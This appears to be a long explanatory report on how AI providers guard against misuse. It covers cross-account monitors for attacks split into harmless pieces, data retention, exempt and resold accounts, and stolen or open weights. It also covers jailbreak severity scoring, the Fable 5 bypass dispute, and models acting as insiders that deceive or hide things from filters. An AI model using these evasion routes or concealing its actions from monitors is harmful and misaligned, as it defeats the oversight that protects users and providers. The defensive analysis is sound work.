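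The researchers then built a monitor that compares conversations from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar earlier requests. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic skips this step, so most users notice no delay.

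| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor clearly helps, but it catches fewer attacks when they are mixed with more harmless traffic. A real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so most of the monitor's flags would be false alarms.

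Six testers also attacked the monitor for two months, using more than a thousand user identities. They found that differences in vocabulary could scatter one attack over several groups, so the researchers had the monitor check neighbouring groups too. The researchers were surprised that the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. It did so because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even after switching accounts.

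Real attackers may also leave more evidence than the pure mosaic argument assumes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent, a model that acts through tools, typically does something harmful, such as accessing login details, several steps before it completes the forbidden task. A monitor can react at that point. The benchmark also has a harder version in which every other request is harmless and unrelated, which spaces out the suspicious ones.

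### Accounts that nobody can link

Sun and colleagues tested a case less favourable to the company, in which attackers can open accounts it can't link to each other and innocent users also ask for every piece an attacker needs. The company then has to work out who will combine the answers, which it can't do by reading the requests. An output filter doesn't help either, because the answers are the same whether one person receives them or several strangers do.

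For an attacker who tries each piece only once, the lowest success rate that even an ideal defence can achieve is

1 − B / D,

where B is the number of innocent requests it blocks and D the number it would have to block to stop every attack. The researchers collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code that the attacks needed, and D came to 1,998, or 17.5% of them. If the company is willing to block only 1%, or about 114, then 1 − 114/1,998 leaves the attacker with a success rate of about 94%.

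The comparison below shows how much the defence depends on knowing who shares answers. In all three cases, it always identifies correctly which piece of a task each request would supply.

| What the defence keeps track of | Attacks that succeed | Innocent requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each account separately, while the attacker uses new ones | 100% | 0% |
| All users together, as if they were one person | 0% | 22.3% |
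| The people who actually combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

Only a defence with information that no real company has could achieve the last result. Among the more realistic defences that blocked at most 1% of innocent requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic, the best still let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

These results look much worse than those of the cross-account monitor, and one of the failed defences was adapted from it. The main difference is the innocent traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web tasks, while Sun and colleagues surrounded theirs with requests for exactly the same pieces. Real traffic probably lies somewhere in between, and Sun and colleagues say their experiment doesn't measure it. A company's defences should work better when few innocent people need the pieces, as with an obscure laboratory technique,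 than when thousands of programmers request them every day.

A company can also be wary of new accounts, which helps if innocent users keep the same accounts and attackers arrive with new ones. In the most favourable case, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking only 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same pieces. But attackers' success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs either reliable evidence of who its users are or a way to make new accounts and repeated attempts expensive.

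### Thirty days of records

A company can compare requests only if it keeps them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it made it mandatory to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, for these models and any later ones with similar abilities. This mainly affected business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, since it already kept consumers' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a jailbreak that sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns visible only across many requests.

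In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty targets. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

The records can be very sensitive because companies give these models client files, source code and medical data. Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. Despite these limits, Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers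 and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally.

In September Anthropic offered a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches the records for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This suits a bank whose login details somebody has stolen, but it is less reassuring if the customer is misusing the model. In the announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring across accounts but doesn't explain whether the software will compare one customer's records with another's.

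OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar system in August. Its automated checks also look across related requests, but OpenAI itself receives a signal and can act on it. The signal includes the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the content.

Thirty-day retention is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to Fable 5.2, released in November, but lets eligible customers use the model without retention until the new system is ready. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check those customers' traffic, but attacks spread over many requests are harder to detect without stored records.

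Even records that include every request can miss a slow attack, because Anthropic deletes requests after 30 days unless something has flagged them. A user who extracted the 16,000 bits at 100 a day would need 160 days, and no 30-day period would contain more than 3,000 of the replies. That many may still look odd, but an attacker with a dozen larger pieces to collect could wait a month between requests, and Anthropic would then have deleted each one before the next arrived.

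An attacker can also split the pieces among several companies, so that each has only part of the evidence. To combine the evidence, the companies would have to share information about their users' requests, which would reduce users' privacy further. Even then, their records would not include what the attacker did with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. In several of the experiments above, an open-weight model planned the attack and combined the answers.

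## Insiders, stolen accounts and copied models

An employee who copies files from a company server they are allowed to use doesn't need to disguise or split them, because the traffic may never cross the firewall, and if it does, it looks like ordinary work. Security specialists call such a person an insider, a term that also covers accounts and programs that already have legitimate access.

### Remote workers under false names

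Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the company's yearly breach report, documents how workers from North Korea used stolen identities to get remote jobs at companies in many industries, mostly as programmers. Some employers were surprised to learn that their best new recruits were among them. Local accomplices ran "laptop farms", rooms full of company laptops that the workers operated from abroad, so that each worker seemed to be in the right country.

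Verizon estimates that the workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each at a time, which suggests there were a few thousand workers. Most of their known activity was aimed at collecting salaries. Some in the industry suspect that the workers also let North Korean hacking groups in, but Verizon could not find enough data to support this.

A firewall could not have stopped these workers, because their employers had given them the laptops and the passwords. Zero trust would not have helped much either, since the account and the device would have passed its checks. The mistake happened during hiring, and Verizon advises companies to verify an applicant's identity at several points in that process.

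### How common insiders are

The insider share of breaches is easy to overstate because it includes breaches caused by employees' mistakes. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that insiders played a part in 35% of the breaches in Verizon's 2024 report. By 2026 the share was 12%.

| Edition | Breaches involving insiders | Breaches from errors | Breaches from deliberate misuse of access |
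|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 25% | 8% |
| 2025 | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| 2026 | 12% | 8% | 3% |

Most of the fall is in errors, such as sending a file to the wrong person. This doesn't necessarily mean employees became more careful. Verizon collected much more data on large extortion and espionage campaigns for the 2026 edition, and each added outside attack lowers the insider share even if insiders behave as before.

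The last column also includes people who meant no harm. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse cases, such as emailing company data to a personal account to work from home. If the motives Verizon knows about are typical, insiders who wanted money, secrets or revenge caused fewer than 2% of all breaches. The true figure may be higher, because insiders often steal data using access their jobs require. Verizon reports that employers discovered many cases only because they reviewed what employees had done before leaving.

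Stolen credentials are a much larger problem. They were the first step in 13% of the breaches where Verizon looked at how attackers got in, down from 22% a year earlier. Part of that drop comes from a new category for attackers who talk their way in, often by telephone. Without that category, the figure would have been 16%. Attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of these breaches, more than any other method of entry that Verizon compared.

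A perimeter defense treats anyone with a valid password as an insider. In one recent campaign, attackers stole the digital keys that connected Salesloft's Drift application to its customers' Salesforce records, then used the keys to copy those records. The keys were genuine, so checking them would not have revealed the theft.

### Customers with fewer filters

The closest AI counterpart to an employee on the internal network is a customer whom the provider has exempted from a filter. Anthropic does this by giving the customer Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with a different filter setting.

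Anthropic reports that one of its testing partners sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. This result doesn't apply to Mythos users, who don't need a jailbreak to get past a filter that Anthropic has lifted for them. The model itself can still refuse their requests, and Anthropic keeps those requests for 30 days by default too.

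Anthropic also limits what each exemption covers. At the June launch, cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. A small number of biology researchers were to get the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters on. A dishonest biologist would still have to get past the cyber filters to use the model to attack a computer network. This applies least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

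A provider's own staff can also be insiders. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, while Fable 5 was passing most biology questions to a weaker model. The company had good reason to allow this, but it means some of its staff can use abilities that the filters keep from the public.

The risk from exemptions grows with the number of people who have them. If each of N exempt users has a probability p of misusing the access in a given year, or of letting somebody else do so, and the cases are independent, the probability of at least one such case is

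1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each exempt user's access has a one in a thousand chance of being misused, independently of the others. The chance of at least one misuse is then about 10% with 100 users and about 63% with 1,000. Nobody knows the real rate, and most misuse would be minor. But a programme that is safe with a few dozen carefully chosen partners may be unsafe with several thousand.

Vetting reduces p but can't bring it to zero, partly because people's circumstances change after the check. One of Verizon's data contributors examined almost 270,000 work computers and found that about one employee in 500 had opened seriously compromising material, such as extremist content. A blackmailer who learned of this could pressure an employee who had no wish to harm anyone.

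A provider could avoid the problem by granting no exemptions. But people who defend computer systems need to look for the same weaknesses as attackers do, and a filter as cautious as Fable 5's blocks much of their work. The more harmless requests a filter blocks, the more people have a good claim to an exemption, so a provider that makes its filter stricter may end up with more insiders.

### Stolen and resold accounts

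Some people buy access to a model from someone who has no right to sell it. In November 2026 Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen these attacks increase since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which other programs call a model.

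The agency mentioned open models and resellers together, so its warning doesn't show how many attackers use each. It also said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. AI made the attackers faster and more persistent, and saved them money. They may have had little need for the most dangerous answers that output filters are meant to block.

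Someone who buys access to Fable from a reseller is still subject to Fable's output filters, but escapes any measures the provider takes based on the user's identity. Verizon reports that between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic took action against 793 malicious users or groups that had sought help with cyberattacks. Such measures are much less effective if a banned user can buy another account the next day.

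Resale also undermines checks that depend on a user's history. OpenAI's stricter treatment of flagged users, for example, doesn't affect an attacker who takes over an account with a clean record. If a reseller sends many customers' requests through one account, the provider can close the account but will struggle to tell which requests came from the same person. This makes it harder to detect an attack split into harmless pieces.

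Stealing an exempt account is more serious. A thief who logs in as a Mythos customer gets the model without the cyber filters, much as a thief with a VPN password gets into a company's internal network. The misuse may also be hard to notice if the customer tests other companies' security, because its normal requests already look like preparations for an attack.

### Copies that run elsewhere

An output filter runs on the provider's computers, but the model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without the filter. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have a model with no external filters, which is less restricted access than Anthropic gives its Mythos customers.

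Stolen weights remain fully usable, unlike the banknotes in Jon Measham's cash machine. The closest equivalent to the ink would be a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge, which some developers try to achieve by filtering the training data.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the file. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another model on them. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and it worries that somebody could release the resulting models without safeguards. Distillation is difficult for Fable 5's classifier to detect, because each answer may be harmless and useful to an honest customer, while the harm comes from collecting them in bulk.

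Nobody has to steal an open-weight model. Users can run it privately and adapt it to their needs. This would suit the banks and law firms that could not accept Anthropic's 30-day records, because no data returns to the developer. But the developer also can't monitor what people do, ban a user or require anyone to use a classifier. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse this training easily. Withdrawing a model from the developer's website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

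The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models lag four to seven months behind closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. For models released between January and September 2025, the Institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The researchers tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for experts. They also had the models attack a series of simulated networks without help. The main network has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

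| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The estimate of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. The Institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than the table suggests.

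The models' own refusals were little obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a short task but complied after a few retries. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The research organisation Epoch AI later found a slightly longer lag for a newer model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cyber skills. The gap may be shorter on general ability, where Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

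These lags limit how long a filter can keep a particular ability scarce. If AISI's range of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match Fable 5, released in June, on cyber tasks between October 2026 and January 2027. An attacker could then get similar help without facing any filter. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Epoch's figure of six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. Counting back from that date gives late March or April, so open models may just have been reaching the level of those jumps.

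A filter can still be worth having for those months. The Institute treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The filter on each new closed model starts another such period. The delay helps only if defenders use it, and the slow repairs Verizon found suggest many companies won't.

### The model as an insider

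Exempt users, account thieves and people who run copies all use a model for their own purposes, but a model can also cause harm that none of its users wanted. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, thinks companies should plan for this as they plan for powerful employees. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), he observes that engineers could trace the behavior of traditional software back to specific code. They can't do this with a large model, yet companies give such models access to sensitive data and let them take important actions.

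Nadella argues that anybody capable enough, with access to important systems, can make mistakes or fall under somebody else's control, so a company's safeguards have to allow for both. This doesn't require assuming that models are malicious. Companies have managed employees in this position for decades by establishing who each person is, limiting what that person can do and keeping records of it. He wants them to do the same with closed and open-weight models, and not to rely on a provider's assurances.

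In Verizon's figures, human insiders cause far more breaches by error than by malice. This suggests that mistakes deserve at least as much attention as bad intentions, though nobody has shown that models fail in the same proportions. A model can also repeat one mistake in thousands of conversations at once, whereas a careless employee usually makes it in one place.

Nadella mainly recommends keeping the controls outside the model. He cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that enforces its permissions. An output filter partly meets this condition because it is a separate system. But it is usually a trained model too, and Nadella warns against using one model that nobody fully understands to monitor another. He accepts that models can usefully test each other, but to limit what a model may access and do, he prefers fixed rules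 whose effects engineers can predict.

His advice also suits the business of Microsoft, which sells cloud services and security products and would benefit if customers bought their controls separately from their models. But the principle is much older than these products and applies equally to a company that builds its own controls.

Output filters have a more specific weakness against a model that acts as an insider. Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to detect misuse by users. An exchange classifier can read a user's request for a disguised answer, but the conversation might contain no such request if a model hid something on its own initiative. Lampson's confinement problem is closer to this case than to an ordinary jailbreak.

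The filter may also be designed to detect the wrong behaviour. A classifier trained to recognise help with weapons and cyberattacks can't be expected to flag a model's false account of its own work. Anthropic's method of having Claude assess its own conversations depends on the model to report honestly, so its results on misuse by users can't show how well it would detect dishonesty by the model itself. Probes that read a model's internal activations don't depend on its answer in the same way, but good results against users' jailbreaks don't establish that a probe would recognise deception by the model.

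How much this matters depends on how often models deceive people without being told to. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, in an automated assessment that covered deception and cooperation with misuse. It expects Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. These results are less reassuring about situations the assessment did not cover, and Anthropic ran the assessment itself.

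Nadella would assume that a model is already compromised and contain it from the start. He wants tamper-proof records of every important action, so that people can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. He also wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. This doesn't depend on a classifier recognising harmful text, but somebody still has to notice a problem in time to intervene.

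## How far one breach spreads

The first computer an intruder breaks into is seldom the one they want. It may belong to a receptionist, while the customer records are on a server elsewhere in the network. Security specialists use the term "lateral movement" for the spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. It is the main reason one failure at the perimeter could expose much more than one computer.

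### From one computer to a whole company

An intruder first needs a foothold, such as a laptop whose owner opened a malicious attachment, and then collects credentials. Windows computers have traditionally kept recent users' login details in memory so that people don't have to keep retyping their passwords, and an intruder who controls the machine can read those details. If an administrator logged in last week to fix a printer driver, the intruder may now have a password that works on hundreds of machines.

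In a flat network, any machine can contact any other. The intruder uses the stolen password to log in to a second computer, collects more credentials there, and repeats this until one gives access to the valuable system. This traffic never passes through the perimeter firewall, and the logins look like an administrator's ordinary work on the machines that receive them.

NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in June 2017, did all this automatically. The hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and sent NotPetya to its customers as a software update. Firewalls let it in because the customers' own computers had requested the update from a trusted supplier. NotPetya then collected credentials from each machine and used them, with Windows administration tools, to copy itself to others. It also exploited a Windows flaw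 that Microsoft had patched in March, but patched computers could still be infected through stolen credentials.

NotPetya got into the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk through a single computer in its Odessa office that had M.E.Doc installed, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. About 150 of its servers stored the network's user accounts and copied their data to one another, so each seemed to be a backup for the rest. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected.

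The usual remedy is segmentation. A company divides its network into zones separated by firewalls, which block all connections except those the business needs. In a flat network of 1,000 machines, an intruder on one machine can try to reach the other 999. If the company splits the network into 20 zones of 50 machines, the intruder can directly reach only 49 others, plus whatever the firewalls allow. Under Bellovin's 1999 proposal, every machine enforces the policy for itself, which in effect makes each machine its own zone.

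Segmentation helps much less if one administrator's password works in every zone, so companies have to divide up their administrators' access too. They also have to find out which connections the business needs and keep the rules up to date. Greenberg reports that some of Maersk's IT managers warned in 2016 about poor segmentation. The company approved a budget for the work but had not finished it when NotPetya arrived.

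### What a broad jailbreak opens

How far a chatbot jailbreak spreads depends on how many other requests the same technique works on, not on movement from machine to machine. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, calls a jailbreak universal only if it supports harmful processes that take many exchanges with the model.

Anthropic distinguishes two lesser kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past the filter only within its safety margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do a specific dangerous task, such as writing one kind of exploit.

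A jailbreak's breadth matters because a serious attack takes several kinds of work. If an attack needs five kinds of help from the model, and a jailbreak has an independent 60% chance of working on each, it has about an 8% chance of working on all five. At 95% each, the chance is about 77%. But an attacker can get some of the help elsewhere, so a narrow jailbreak may still be useful if it supplies the missing piece. Anthropic says its most capable models can themselves carry out much of an intrusion, including lateral movement, and it designed Fable 5's classifiers to cover those tasks as well as exploit writing.

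A universal jailbreak exposes so much because all of the model's abilities are in the same set of weights, and nothing separates its knowledge of hacking from its knowledge of web design. The jailbreak also gets past the model's own refusals. The closest equivalent to network segmentation is using separate classifiers for separate subjects. A trick that makes the cyber classifier label an attack as routine maintenance probably won't help with a question about biological viruses. But a cipher that none of the classifiers can decode could give an attacker access to every subject at once.

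Network intruders who have collected passwords and spread to other machines still have access after the first computer is repaired. A jailbreaker gains no lasting access to the AI company's systems, so once the company blocks the technique, the attacker keeps the answers already received but can't use it to get more. But a universal jailbreak works on the whole domain from the start, whereas lateral movement takes time and gives defenders a chance to notice it.

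### Anthropic's severity scale

In June 2026, AI companies had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

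| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
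| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Anthropic explains that capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could be very hard to operate and still produce something that impresses a professional hacker. Producing many false leads along with a few real vulnerabilities lowers a jailbreak's capability gain, because the attacker still needs the expertise to tell them apart.

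If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, even if it is public, effortless and works on everything. This makes sense if the purpose is to estimate how much new danger a jailbreak creates. It also means a jailbreak can become less severe without anybody fixing it, as competitors' and open-weight models catch up.

Reviewers might raise the resulting severity level if a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another unrepaired weakness. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

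Using the scale still takes a good deal of judgment. To score capability gain, a reviewer has to know what every other available tool can do and infer from a few demonstrations what else the technique might unlock. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product also has an interest in low scores. The dispute over Fable 5, which began before the scale existed, centred on these problems.

### The suspension of Fable 5

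Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

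Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards while testing the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

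The next day, at about 1 p.m. in Washington, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company told Axios that officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. An administration official said the government had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

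Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country. The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting everybody out. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also covered cyber defenders at America's international partners.

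The order's legal basis was unusual. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order.

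Negotiations took more than two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. On June 30 he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

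By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

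### How serious the gap was

The two sides described the bypass very differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix anything.

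Anthropic replied on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially a request to review code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, no leading developer could release anything.

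Anthropic later supported this with tests. Weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written for Amazon. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, so its capability gain on the draft scale would be zero and it would count as informational.

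This is strong evidence about the examples in the report, but there are two reasons not to accept Anthropic's account in full. First, the June 12 statement doesn't mention the exploit code, which the company disclosed on June 30. Anthropic's rules prohibit Fable 5 from generating exploits, so the bypass produced output that the filter was supposed to block, even though the exploit was an easy one. Second, a technique that works on easy vulnerabilities may also work on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check.

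The government published even less. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials, and Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. No official has released a test in which the bypass let Fable 5 do something that other public models could not.

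Most of the outside specialists who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same abilities and whether his department had tested them all against one standard.

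Still, Anthropic had given officials a reason to be alarmed. It had kept the first Mythos model from the public in April because of the model's hacking abilities, and it said Fable 5's filters made a model of that class safe to release. An official who took this seriously could reasonably treat any hole in the filters as urgent until someone had shown how far it went. That would justify a quick investigation, and perhaps a short pause, more easily than keeping Fable 5 from everyone for nineteen days.

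### What Mythos 5 had to do with it

A bypass of Fable 5's cyber filter can't by itself explain why the order included Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that filter for Mythos 5's cybersecurity partners, so they had no cyber filter to bypass.

Lutnick gave a reason that covers both models. He wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use them, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The worry is who can get hold of the underlying model. Such a service could get the model's abilities through a broken filter, or through a careless or dishonest Mythos customer.

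Officials also spoke about Mythos and Fable almost interchangeably. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken "Mythos", and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official expected this to take a few weeks. Repairing Fable's filter would not have met that condition.

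The government was also reportedly worried about Mythos before Fable 5 existed. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos Preview, the earlier version. The company then disclosed about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China, and Anthropic cut off its access at their request. Herrera and Nolan take most of this from the Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the Post relied on anonymous sources and that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

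*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source who said suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

The order in which the models came back supports the same conclusion. If officials had objected mainly to the missing filters, we would expect them to have held Mythos 5 back longest. Instead they released it first, but only to organisations they had approved by name. Fable 5 had to wait because it was open to anyone, so its safety depended on the filter. The most likely explanation is that Amazon's report determined when the government acted, while an older worry about who had access to Mythos helps to explain why the order went so far. The evidence for that worry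 comes mostly from anonymous sources, but Lutnick's stated reason and the inclusion of Mythos 5 both support it.

### One repair for every user

The order shut down far more than the bypass had exposed. Anthropic's users were like machines on a flat network, because the company had no reliable way to separate some from others. Mythos 5 could return earlier because its customers were known organisations that Lutnick could put on a list. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have kept serving most of its American users throughout.

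Nobody could have switched off the firewalls of thousands of companies with one letter, but repairs also had to happen company by company. Microsoft had released its patch about fifteen weeks before NotPetya, and many companies still hadn't installed it everywhere. Verizon's median of 43 days for a complete repair suggests that patching hasn't become much faster. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own systems, so when Fable 5 came back on July 1, the new classifier covered every user immediately, without customers having to install anything.

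The nineteen days include the negotiations, so they don't show how long the repair itself took, and Anthropic might have moved more slowly if it hadn't been under an order. A software patch can also remove a programming error completely, whereas the retrained classifier targets one known technique and may miss a variation that nobody has tried yet.

The repair also affected every user at once, causing extra false positives in coding and debugging even for people who had never tried to get past the filter. A mistake in a future update would spread in the same way. If a new version of the classifier stopped recognising some kind of attack, every account would have the gap as soon as Anthropic installed that version.

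## Agents that act through tools

A chatbot can only write, so its answer is the obvious place to look for harm. An agent can do harm through tools such as a browser, a code runner or email before it writes an answer, and the answer may show no trace of it.

### A clean answer after a harmful task

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails. The agent can read the employee's mail and the company's files, and can open web pages. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains a prompt injection.

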